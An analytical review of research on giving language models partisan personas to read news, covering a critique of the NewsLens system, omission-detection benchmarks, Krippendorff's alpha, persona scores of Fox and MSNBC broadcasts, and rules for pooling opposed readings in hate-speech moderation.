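If the model copied entries from its prompt, the experiment without the Propaganda Detector would also need a different interpretation. Bose reports that the both-missing lists became vaguer without the detector, with entries such as a timeline of events or details of Pakistan's response, and takes this as evidence that the detector makes omissions more precise. But the precise entries are the ones in the prompt, and the vaguer ones varied from article to article, as real findings should. The lists may have become less precise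 just because the model copied less.

The divergence score can also come from the examples in the prompts. The progressive prompt gives "Article emphasises civilian suffering, aligning with progressive anti-war values" as an example of a framing, and the conservative prompt gives "Article frames military response as measured, aligning with national security values". These share 4 of their 16 distinct words ("article", "aligning", "with" and "values"), so their divergence is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Two analysts who ignored the article and copied their examples would therefore score almost the same as the recalculated average for conservative outlets.

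The lenses could come from a model's skew or its knowledge of politics, but these prompts add a third possible source, the beliefs of the person who wrote them. In the examples, Bose tells the progressive analyst to care about civilian casualties and the conservative one to care about terrorism, so part of the contrast between their readings may come from Bose's own idea of how the two sides see Kashmir.

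### Finding what isn't there

Language models have difficulty spotting omissions even without misleading examples. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. It scored their answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which penalises both missed items and false alarms. The best model scored 71.2. Qwen2.5-72B scored 30.4 and Mixtral 8x7B scored 14.7, and both are much larger than the models from the same developers that NewsLens uses. Three of the models were also tested on finding inserted lines and did far better at that, scoring at least 86. Newer models may have improved, but NewsLens gives its small models a harder task because they have no original to compare the article with.

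Fu, Shrivastava and their colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, which a model uses to look back at earlier text. It can focus only on words that are present, not on a gap. When they put a marker wherever they had removed something, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. A news analyst can't add these markers, because nobody knows in advance where an article's gaps are.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a more practical problem when they had language models check notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. They had removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They measured how often the checker scored the flawed note below an intact copy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Across eight designs, the checkers did so 79 to 94 percent of the time for additions and alterations but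 only 50 to 63 percent of the time for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem.

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a specific question about each fact. It is only a partial remedy, since the more sensitive of two versions flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones.

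A news article has no transcript to check it against, but other outlets often cover the same news. In the wage story, a checker could collect facts from the council's minutes and other papers' reports, then check whether the article includes them, such as the old wage and the names of the councillors who voted no. NewsLens already has the articles it needs for this, because they come in groups about the same events, but it currently analyses each one in isolation. Facts from The Hindu, NDTV and Al Jazeera could form a checklist for Republic World, and readers could then trace every reported omission to a source.

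A model can miss an omission even when it has a good reference text. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could detect when a news preview (a headline and an image) misleads by leaving out context from the full article. Openly available models often failed to compare the preview with the article correctly, although extra training made a small model perform as well as one almost 30 times its size. Someone also has to decide which missing facts matter, since every article leaves out most of what happened. Opposed lenses could help with this, because a progressive and a conservative might choose differently from the same checklist.

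### What a sound replication needs

*MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), a later system for detecting media bias, avoids several of these flaws. Its three agents separately examine a text for biased language, supporting evidence and framing, and the system combines their findings into one verdict. None of the agents has a political role, so the system provides no evidence about ideological lenses, but the way its developers tested it is a good example to follow.

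Joshi and colleagues tested the system on 4,121 sentences that experts had labelled as biased or neutral. The full system classified 84.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 71.1 percent for its first agent alone. Its F1 score differed by only 0.06 points out of 100 between two runs.

The system's advantage over a single model depends on which model it is compared with. On a test set of 1,000 sentences, the full system was right 83.5 percent of the time and its first agent alone 69.7 percent, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. A larger model from another developer, working alone, reached 80.5 percent, which narrows the gap to 3 points.

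Joshi and colleagues' system also checks that the passages its agents quote appear in the text. NewsLens needs a stricter check, because theirs accepts partial matches with as little as 30 percent overlap. Omissions remain a weakness of the system. When the researchers examined 100 biased sentences that it had missed, 46 involved an omission.

A replication of NewsLens should first replace the worked examples with ones from an unrelated subject. To test whether the system copies from its examples, the researchers could include an odd omission in one, such as the price of fish, and check whether it appears in the omission maps.

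Researchers should run every analyst several times on each article, then measure how much two runs of the same analyst diverge and how much opposed analysts diverge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two progressive readings of an article diverged by 0.80 on average, and a progressive and a conservative reading by 0.85. The score of 0.85 could look impressive even though the political roles accounted for only 0.05 of it.

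Bose's argument for separate analysts needs a test too. Researchers could use one prompt to get both readings in a single answer, then have raters compare these with the separate analysts' readings, without knowing which method produced which. The raters would judge whether the separate readings were more specific and better supported. The wider evidence on debating agents supports isolation, but it doesn't show that two isolated analysts find more in an article than one well-instructed analyst does.

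*Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses language models to track the topics, tone, political lean and facts of news coverage in near real time. Coverage gathered this way could supply the hundreds of articles needed to compare outlets, as well as the facts needed to check for omissions.

Bose plans to analyse at least 50 articles on ten topics, remove each agent in turn, and track how outlets' framing of a story changes over weeks. The plans don't include a baseline run in which the two analysts have no political role, though it would cost very little because the system runs on free hardware.

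## Do partisan personas score the same broadcasts differently?

NewsLens gives its readings in words, and its divergence score partly measures word choice. In *Embracing Dialectic Intersubjectivity*, Kang, Thorson and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o give Fox News and MSNBC transcripts numerical scores as a Democrat, as a Republican and with no persona. The run with no persona supplies the default reading that Bose's study lacks. They released a preprint in February 2025, and *Social Science Computer Review* published the journal version online that December.

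### Why coders are expected to agree

In content analysis, researchers write instructions that people called coders apply to each text to turn it into data. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example close to the task Kang and colleagues set. Five coders read newspaper articles about an election and rated how each article portrayed the challenger, from a sure loser (0) to a likely winner (3).

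If the coders disagree widely, their ratings may reflect who did the coding rather than anything in the articles, and another team couldn't reproduce them. Journals therefore usually want evidence that coders who worked separately gave similar answers. Counting matches isn't enough, because coders sometimes match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

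α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative value means the coders disagree more than expected by chance.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two coders, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.4. Between them they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. If these 20 labels were paired at random, the probability that a pair would differ is 2 × 14/20 × 6/19, or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60 percent of the items, but that is barely better than chance because both use 0 so often.

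When the labels have an order, alpha can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. In the election example, alpha was 0.76, but it would have been 0.48 if every disagreement had counted equally, because most of the coders' disagreements were by only one step.

*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual guide to Krippendorff's alpha: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These cut-offs are conventions, and *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) notes that some guidelines accept values just above 0.4 on a similar measure.

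### Disagreement as information

Kang and colleagues object that coders who share an outlook can agree and still miss how other people understand a text, a problem they call "reliable invalidity". Suppose a team of progressives codes the wage story's sentence about Maria Keller's diner as a plea on behalf of employers. Their alpha could be close to 1 even if most conservatives would call the sentence plain reporting. When agreement is low, researchers usually retrain the coders or tighten the instructions. In a study of partisan media, that could remove the difference they should be studying.

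The alternative is to recruit at least two coders from each community and give all of them the same instructions. If coders agree within each community but agreement across the two communities is low, careless coding is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can then study how the two communities' readings relate, an approach Kang and colleagues call "dialectic intersubjectivity". The term covers the relations between people's perspectives whether or not those people agree. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) presents this approach as a new goal for content analysis, which would coordinate divergent readings instead of trying to make coders converge.

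In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works and describe the same shift in research on language processing, from treating disagreement between coders as noise to treating it as a signal. For example, people's political and racial attitudes correlate with which comments they consider toxic.

Baden and colleagues also defend what they call valid disagreement, but they trace it to the text. A text may give too few clues to settle its meaning, support several meanings at once, or fit two of the researchers' categories equally well. In their view, content analysis must not depend on what audiences take from a text, because that also depends on the audience's beliefs and circumstances. Kang and colleagues want to study that dependence. On Baden and colleagues' account, a gap between a Democrat's score and a Republican's would be evidence about the broadcast only if the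 broadcast allowed both readings.

Consistency is also weaker evidence when the coders are machines. If two people independently arrive at the same unusual reading, that is some reason to think others in their community would too. A language model that misreads a text will probably misread it the same way next time. Baden and colleagues similarly note that computers' classification errors are always structured.

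### Six versions of GPT-4o

Kang and colleagues collected transcripts from June to October 2020 that mentioned both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and kept those of 7,500 to 8,000 words. This left 242 from MSNBC and 259 from Fox, so they randomly selected 242 of the Fox transcripts to match. They split each transcript into chunks of 2,000 words and word pieces. GPT-4o then scored the sentiment towards each candidate from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), at temperature 0 to limit random variation.

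Three of the six versions used GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it. For the other three, Kang and colleagues trained the model further on 5,750 people's answers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The questions covered demographics, ideology, views of the two parties, and trust in Fox and MSNBC. This training could teach the model which traits and attitudes go together, but it included no examples of how anyone had interpreted a broadcast.

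The table shows the average scores in the preprint. The net score is Biden's score minus Trump's, so a positive number favours Biden.

| Version | Fox: Biden | Fox: Trump | Fox: net | MSNBC: Biden | MSNBC: Trump | MSNBC: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no persona | −0.34 | 0.37 | −0.71 | 0.16 | −0.74 | 0.90 |
| Original, Democrat | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.22 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.82 |
| Original, Republican | −0.59 | 1.17 | −1.76 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
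| Tuned, no persona | −0.30 | 0.52 | −0.82 | 0.21 | −0.67 | 0.88 |
| Tuned, Democrat | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.96 | 1.15 |
| Tuned, Republican | −0.42 | 1.32 | −1.74 | 0.06 | 0.26 | −0.20 |

All six versions scored Fox as kinder to Trump than to Biden, though the difference was slight for the tuned Democrat. All but the tuned Republican scored MSNBC as kinder to Biden.

The personas' scores differed mainly for Trump. On Fox, the tuned personas' scores were 1.40 points apart for Trump and 0.24 for Biden. On MSNBC, they were 1.22 points apart for Trump and 0.13 for Biden.

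This makes it doubtful that the personas were scoring the coverage. A Republican who admires Trump could easily think that MSNBC treats him badly, but the tuned Republican persona scored MSNBC's coverage of him as mildly favourable. It may have been reporting a Republican's opinion of Trump rather than of the broadcast. Kang and colleagues had the model reply only with numbers, so it gave no reasons that could be checked. The NewsLens analysts, despite their faults, name the phrases they object to.

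### Agreement within and across parties

To measure agreement, Kang and colleagues took a random sample of 224 chunks, half from each station, and calculated the version of alpha for ordered scores. These are the most informative of the 15 pairs:

| Pair | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Original and tuned, no persona | 0.86 |
| Original Democrat and tuned Democrat | 0.85 |
| Original Republican and tuned Republican | 0.68 |
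| Original with no persona and original Democrat | 0.73 |
| Original with no persona and original Republican | 0.36 |
| Original Democrat and original Republican | 0.07 |
| Tuned Democrat and tuned Republican | −0.18 |

The results follow the predicted pattern. Personas from the same party agreed fairly well, although the Republican pair only just passed the 0.67 threshold. For all four pairs of a Democrat and a Republican, agreement was between −0.18 and 0.07.

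But the two coders in each party are hardly independent. The two Democrats are the same model with the same persona description, and one has had some extra training. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes stability, whether a coder repeats their own work consistently, from replicability, whether independent coders reach the same result. He warns that choosing coders from among close acquaintances inflates agreement. The Democrats' alpha of 0.85 is good evidence that their reading persists after the extra training, but poor evidence that two separate Democrats would agree. Human coders can also be unstable, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which coders were inconsistent with their own answers about 25 percent of the time.

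The alphas across parties are also easy to misread. A value near or below zero can mean that the two readings have nothing in common, or only that one coder scores everything higher. In an invented example, a Democrat scores the treatment of Trump in four chunks as −2, −1, −1 and 0, and a Republican scores the same chunks as 0, 1, 1 and 2. Both coders put the chunks in the same order, and their scores correlate perfectly.

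The two readers' scores are always 2 points apart, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 4 when measured as the squared difference. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 3.43, which makes alpha 1 − 4/3.43 = −0.17. The version of alpha for ordered scores gives −0.22. The tuned personas' alpha of −0.18 could therefore come from two readers who rank the broadcasts identically, with one scoring them all higher by a fixed amount.

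The averages suggest that a shift of this kind explains much of the disagreement. Both tuned personas scored MSNBC as more favourable to Biden than Fox was, the Democrat by 1.25 points and the Republican by 1.54. Kang and colleagues don't report whether the personas also ranked individual broadcasts differently. This matters for ideological lenses because, if the Republican's score were always the Democrat's plus a constant, a researcher who had one reading would learn nothing more about any particular broadcast from the other. Subtracting one persona's score from the other's for each transcript would show whether some broadcasts divide them much more than others.

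### The default reading and the Democrat persona

The default reading agreed with the original Democrat persona at 0.73 and with the original Republican persona at 0.36. Kang and colleagues take this as support for earlier research that found a liberal bias in language models. The default's average net score was also closer to the Democrat's. On Fox, it was 0.49 points from the Democrat's and about 1.05 from the Republican's. On MSNBC, it was less than 0.1 from the Democrat's and about 0.75 from the Republican's.

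This result shows only that the Republican instruction changed the scores more than the Democratic one did. A left-leaning model would be expected to produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the Republican persona were a caricature, or if the default scores were accurate and the Democrat persona stayed close to them. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a fair reader would score the broadcasts, and Kang and colleagues had no human coders to provide those scores.

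How well a default reading can stand in for a progressive one depends on the text. On MSNBC, the original Democrat persona barely changed the default result. On Fox, the same persona cut the apparent advantage for Trump by more than two-thirds, so the default reading isn't simply a Democratic one.

The default and the Democrat persona also agreed slightly more than the two Republican personas did (0.73 versus 0.68), but that difference may be due to the choice of chunks. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend resampling the data to calculate a range of plausible values, which in their election example ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Kang and colleagues give no such range. They could also have used every chunk, since all six versions had already scored the full set of transcripts. The difference between 0.73 and 0.36 is much too large to be explained by the choice of chunks.

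### Like-minded and cross-cutting broadcasts

Kang and colleagues claim that partisan personas diverge most when each one reads its own side's media. The Wasserstein distance between the tuned Democrat's net scores for MSNBC and the tuned Republican's net scores for Fox was 3.38 out of a possible 8. When each persona scored the other side's station, the distance was 0.88. They connect this with research on polarisation, and suggest that coverage from their own side drives partisans apart while coverage from the other side brings them together.

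Both comparisons mix the effect of the persona with the difference between the stations, because the two personas score different broadcasts. Even with no persona, GPT-4o scored the two stations 1.61 points apart. In the like-minded comparison, the Democrat scores the station that favours Biden and the Republican scores the one that favours Trump, so the difference between the stations adds to the difference between the personas. In the cross-cutting comparison, the stations are swapped and the two differences nearly cancel out.

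To see how much of the result this explains, imagine two personas that don't distinguish between friendly and hostile media. The Democrat adds 0.75 to every broadcast's default net score, and the Republican subtracts 0.75.

| Scorer | Fox | MSNBC |
|---|---|---|
| Default (real averages) | −0.71 | 0.90 |
| Imaginary Democrat | 0.04 | 1.65 |
| Imaginary Republican | −1.46 | 0.15 |

These two are 3.11 points apart on like-minded media (1.65 + 1.46) and 0.11 apart on cross-cutting media (0.15 − 0.04). The real tuned personas' averages differed by 2.89 and 0.10. A constant shift therefore closely reproduces the pattern without any special response to like-minded coverage.

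The reported distances also don't fit the averages very well. Kang and colleagues report a like-minded distance of 3.38, but their averages and spreads for whole transcripts allow at most about 3.3. They may have calculated the distance from individual chunks, whose scores vary more.

Partisan personas do score the same broadcasts differently. In the preprint's supplementary table, the tuned personas' net scores differed by 1.64 on Fox and 1.35 on MSNBC, and both differences are large and statistically significant. But every broadcast is like-minded for one persona and cross-cutting for the other, so these differences can't show which kind of coverage has the larger effect.

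Comparing each persona's reading with the default is a rough test of whether like-minded coverage makes the personas more partisan. If it does, each persona should differ more from the default on its own side's station.

| Persona | Departure on own side's station | Departure on other side's station |
|---|---|---|
| Original Democrat | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Tuned Democrat | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Original Republican | 1.04 | 0.76 |
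| Tuned Republican | 1.03 | 1.11 |

These results give no general support to the idea that personas become more partisan when they read friendly media. Only the original Republican persona fits that idea, departing further from the default on Fox than on MSNBC. Both Democratic personas also departed further on Fox, and the tuned Republican departed about equally on the two stations. The test isn't decisive, because the default may read MSNBC much as a Democrat would, which would make the Democratic personas' departures there look too small.

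The tuning had a clearer effect, raising the difference between the Democrat and Republican personas from 0.67 to 1.35 on MSNBC, but only from 1.54 to 1.64 on Fox. In Kang and colleagues' own tests on MSNBC, tuning moved the Democrat significantly towards Biden and the Republican significantly towards Trump. This contradicts their statement that the personas' partisan bias did not vary significantly between the original and tuned models. It's not obvious why tuning on survey answers changed the scores for MSNBC so much more than those for Fox, since the survey asked about trust in both.

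### More than party in the persona

The personas differed in more than their politics. The Democrat was "a woman in her 20s, Black, with a college degree" and a middle income. The Republican was a white man in his 50s with a high-school education and an upper-middle income. Kang and colleagues based these descriptions on Pew Research Center reports about each party's supporters, to make the personas typical.

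As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 1.64-point difference on Fox comes from party and how much from age, race, sex, education or income. The model might have scored Fox's coverage of Trump differently as a young Black woman than as an older white man, even if both personas had been Republicans.

Combining traits that are common in a party doesn't necessarily produce a typical member. Most Democrats are not young Black women with degrees. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a group's average predicts how an individual member codes a text. In one study they cite, people's moral values affected their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. Because the persona study uses only one persona for each party, it also can't show how much Democrats differ among themselves, although its argument depends on comparing disagreement within and between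 communities.

Researchers could easily fix this by changing only the word "Democrat" or "Republican" in the description. The six traits have two options each, which makes 64 possible personas. Scoring the same transcripts with all 64 would separate the effect of party from the effects of the other five traits, and would show how much personas from the same party disagree.

The personas may also have reacted to the stations themselves. Transcripts often contain the names of hosts or programmes, and in the experiments on text coding, party and outlet names shifted models' labels even when the words stayed the same. The tuned versions had also learned how much people with different political views trust Fox and MSNBC. Removing names from a sample of transcripts would help show whether the personas disagreed about what the broadcasts said or about who was speaking.

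Kang and colleagues compared the personas with one another and with the default model, but not with actual Democrats or Republicans. They leave that to future research and suggest recruiting human coders whose profiles match the personas.

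## What happens when opposed readings must yield one decision?

NewsLens can leave readers with two conflicting accounts of an article, because Bose treats disagreement as the result, not as a problem to resolve. A moderator, however, has to reach one decision. Suppose someone posts this comment under the wage story: "Diner owners are parasites. Run them out of town." A progressive reading might be that the comment expresses crude anger at employers, and a conservative one that it abuses people like Maria Keller. The newspaper can print both readings, but it must either delete the comment or leave it up.

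Reaching one decision from opposed readings requires a rule, and the more often the readings differ, the more the choice of rule matters. Researchers have measured how often such readings differ on hate speech.

### Similar accuracy, different thresholds

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models take the Political Compass Test while playing the 200,000 invented people from PersonaHub. Each model's own answers determined where a persona fell on the compass. For each model, the researchers picked 400 extreme personas, 100 from each corner. Playing these personas, three text models judged whether each of 10,000 posts was hate speech, and three models that can process images judged 458 memes.

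The personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B judged 78.0 percent of the posts correctly with no persona and an average of 78.3 percent with one. Civelli and colleagues call the changes negligible for every model, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the image models, fell from 63.8 to 57.3 percent.

The persona's politics changed the threshold for calling a post hateful. With Llama 3.1 70B, right-authoritarian personas flagged 31.5 percent of the posts and left-libertarian ones flagged 36.7 percent, which is about 520 more posts. Based on the reported error rates, roughly 210 of those extra flags were correct and 310 were wrong. These nearly cancel out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point, even though the two groups of personas would remove different posts.

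Civelli and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between pairs of personas on the 10,000 general posts and on a second set of 688 hateful statements about political groups.

| Model | General posts, same corner | General posts, different corners | Political statements, same corner | Political statements, different corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
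| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Personas from the same corner agreed more in every case, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Civelli and colleagues conclude that ideological groups become more cohesive as models grow. The results for the general posts fit that conclusion, but on the political statements same-corner agreement was lowest in the largest model, so its personas differed more from everyone, including their own side. Three models from two developers are also too few to establish an effect of size.

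### Hate speech against political groups

For the political statements, Civelli and colleagues also compared 200 personas from the far left of the economic axis with 200 from the far right. They report odds ratios, which here divide the left personas' odds of flagging a statement by the right personas' odds, so a ratio above 1 means that the left personas flagged more. The odds are the share of statements flagged divided by the share not flagged. With Llama 3.1 70B, the left personas flagged 69.6% of attacks on liberals (odds of 2.29) and the right personas flagged 51.0% (odds of 1.04), a ratio of about 2.2.

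| Target | Left personas, Llama 70B | Right personas, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
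| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

The smallest model's left personas flagged more content than its right personas, whoever the target was. A platform could largely correct that by giving left and right personas different thresholds. In the two larger models, personas were more sensitive to attacks on their own side, and a single threshold per persona would not correct this.

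Annotators had labelled all 688 statements hateful, so the test measures only how often a persona misses hateful statements. It can't show whether a right-wing persona that catches more attacks on Republicans also flags more fair criticism of Republicans. The personas were also extreme, so a moderate progressive and a moderate conservative would probably differ less.

### One comment, three outcomes

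In an invented example, three readers score the comment about diner owners from 0 (acceptable) to 100 (clear abuse). The progressive persona gives it 40, the default reader 45 and the conservative persona 95.

| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vote: remove if most readers score it 50 or more | 1 of 3 | Stays up |
| Average: remove if the mean is 50 or more | (40 + 45 + 95) ÷ 3 = 60 | Removed |
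| Referral: ask a person if scores differ by more than 30 | 95 − 40 = 55 | A person decides |

A vote ignores the strength of each reader's judgement. An average includes it, but gives the most influence to the reader with the most extreme scores, which may be extreme only because the persona is a caricature. In Kang and colleagues' broadcast study, GPT-4o's scores moved much further from the default with a Republican persona than with a Democratic one.

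The default reader isn't a neutral tie-breaker either. In the same study it agreed far more with the Democrat than with the Republican, so a panel of a progressive, a default and a conservative reader may have a built-in progressive majority. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tried to balance its panel with Grok 4.1 as the rightmost judge, GPT-4.1 mini as the leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a centrist. The three still gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5, where positive scores mean left-leaning, which suggests that judges with different politics can misplace the centre in the same direction.

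Without the default reader, the vote on the comment is tied. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) counts a tied vote as offensive. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses six automated judges and requires four votes to label a text as hate speech, so a three–three split counts as not hateful. When a panel has only two opposed readers, every disagreement is a tie, so the tie rule decides the label.

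A rule that treats both sides alike can still protect them unequally. Suppose a platform removes a post only if a left persona and a right persona both flag it. It can't remove more posts than the less sensitive persona flags. With Llama 3.1 70B, it would remove at most 41 percent of the hateful statements about left-wingers and 63 percent of those about right-wingers. If one flag were enough, it would remove at least 61 and 76 percent, respectively. The statements about right-wingers may be more blatant, so these figures don't prove that either rule is unfair.

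### Pooling partisan models

Researchers pool opposed readings in the hope that readers with different biases will correct each other's mistakes. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, before persona prompts were common. They took RoBERTa, a 2019 language model used mostly to classify text, and further trained separate copies on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They then trained each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation.

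The copies trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient with sources such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning copies did the reverse. Feng and colleagues then pooled the partisan models. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two labels.

| Task | RoBERTa without partisan training | Best single partisan model | Partisan models pooled |
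|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first dataset | 88.74 | 88.78 | 90.21 |
| Hate speech, second dataset | 90.26 | 90.19 | 91.84 |
| Misinformation | 88.80 | 88.61 | 90.88 |

On misinformation, the pool beat ordinary RoBERTa by 2.08 points and the best partisan copy of it by 2.27, so ordinary RoBERTa did better than any of the partisan copies.

The main results compare the pool only with single models, not with a pool of politically similar ones. The second comparison is essential because pooling can raise accuracy without political diversity. If three coders are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority of them is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 percent of the time, even if all three share the same politics. Real models share many mistakes, so they gain less, but a gain of two points doesn't require opposed politics. The pool also mixed news with Reddit,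 which could have added useful variety. A fair test would compare the mixed pool with three others: one of ordinary RoBERTa copies, one of left-leaning copies and one of right-leaning copies.

In two of Feng and colleagues' examples, a simple vote among the four partisan copies of RoBERTa would have tied. Both right-leaning copies accepted a false item about Donald Trump's claims on crime, and both left-leaning copies accepted a false item about Bernie Sanders's claims on water prices in Flint. RoBERTa without partisan training got both right. Feng and colleagues note that people may need to resolve disagreements among partisan models.

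### Structured arguments between two models

Another way to combine readings is to make the readers argue. Chang (2024), in *EVINCE*, describes a procedure in which two copies of a model, or two different models, spread their confidence over the possible labels and defend their choices. They begin with instructions to be highly contentious. As their answers converge, the program lowers the contentiousness and finally asks for a joint conclusion. A separate routine, also run on a language model, scores the quality of each side's arguments. The final answer is a weighted average:

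P = (Ω_A P_A + Ω_B P_B) / (Ω_A + Ω_B)

P_A and P_B are the two models' final confidences, and Ω_A and Ω_B are the scores for their arguments.

The weights can decide the outcome. If the scorer gave the progressive and default readings of the diner comment a weight of 1 and the conservative reading 0.25, the average would fall from 60 to 48 and the comment would stay up. The scorer may also have a political skew, which could lead it to rate one side's arguments as more reasonable.

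Chang (2024), in *Uncovering Biases with Reflective Large Language Models*, applied the procedure to news articles about political scandals. American crowd workers who had declared their party had already labelled how negatively or positively biased each article was, with one label from a Democrat and one from a Republican. One copy of GPT-4 defended the existing label and another opposed it, but neither simulated a Democrat or a Republican. If the models don't converge, or the argument scores remain inconsistent, the article goes to a human expert.

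The human labels followed party lines. Democrats tended to see more negative bias in coverage of Democratic scandals, and Republicans in coverage of Republican ones. Chang reports that the dialogue's ratings typically fell between the two. The article-by-article results, which cover 31 articles, give a different picture:

| Human labels | Dialogue's label | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat and Republican differ | Same as the Democrat's | 13 |
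| Democrat and Republican differ | Same as the Republican's | 6 |
| Democrat and Republican differ | Between the two | 2 |
| Democrat and Republican agree | Same as theirs | 7 |
| Democrat and Republican agree | Different from theirs | 3 |

In 13 of the 21 disputed articles, the labels were only one step apart, so there was no middle label to choose. In the other eight, the dialogue chose a middle label twice. It looks centrist mainly because it sided with Democrats on 13 articles and Republicans on six, not because it compromised. Taking sides may be reasonable if the chosen side was right each time. The 13–6 split is weak evidence of a lean towards the Democrats, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

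The dialogue's labels differed from GPT-4's initial ratings of the articles on Democratic scandals by an average of 0.69 steps, which Chang first presented as evidence of substantial debiasing. But nobody had correct labels for these articles, so the difference doesn't show that the new labels were better. In a September 2026 revision of *EVINCE*, Chang accepts that these data have no neutral ground truth. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes a later system whose ratings also tend to fall between those of the two parties, but it reuses the same partisan labels and so has the same problem.

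The revision also withdraws a theorem from earlier versions, which claimed to prove that the best pairing joins a confident model with an undecided one. The mathematics supports only the much weaker claim that averaging two models' answers never does worse than the models do on average. The average can still do worse than the better model. If the right probability is 90 percent and the models answer 90 and 50, their average is 70, which is wrong even though the first model was right.

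Chang now states the effect of a dialogue on accuracy as

change = (1 − p)r − pf

A dialogue changes accuracy by (1 − p)r − pf, where p is the share of initial answers that are correct, r is the share of wrong answers that the dialogue repairs, and f is the share of correct answers that it spoils. If a dialogue repairs 30 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of correct ones, a model that starts at 80 percent accuracy gains 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A model that starts at 90 percent loses 1.5 points, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to spoil. Convergence between two models doesn't measure r or f, because the models can agree on a wrong answer.

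Chang's experiments didn't measure r or f, and they didn't test a model alone with as many attempts as the dialogue had. A plain vote might do as well as the dialogue. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including *Debate or Vote* (2025), for the finding that majority voting captures most of the gains from debate on many benchmarks.

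Argument between partisans can still help when a question has a correct answer. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* that Democratic and Republican personas showed partisan bias but reached more accurate beliefs by deliberating. Whether the diner comment is abuse is partly a question of values, so accuracy is a less useful standard for it.

### Pooled personas in 2025 and 2026

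Upravitelev and colleagues had three models judge which of two stories was more like a third while adopting 31 personas. Eighteen personas had a profession or a method of interpretation, such as a postcolonial critic, and 13 were laypeople, such as a taxi driver. The professional personas were slightly less accurate individually, but a vote among them was right 76.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the laypeople. The researchers attribute this to the professionals' greater variety, which made their mistakes overlap less. But the main comparison used 200 items, so the advantage amounts to between one and two items.

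Pooling also scored only 1.3 percentage points higher than one strong model on its own. A vote among all 93 combinations of persona and model scored 75.8 percent, while Gemma 3 27B scored 74.5 percent when told that it was an eighth-grader. The vote's lead over the best persona was larger, but that persona's score of 67.7 percent was an average across the three models, one of which was weak.

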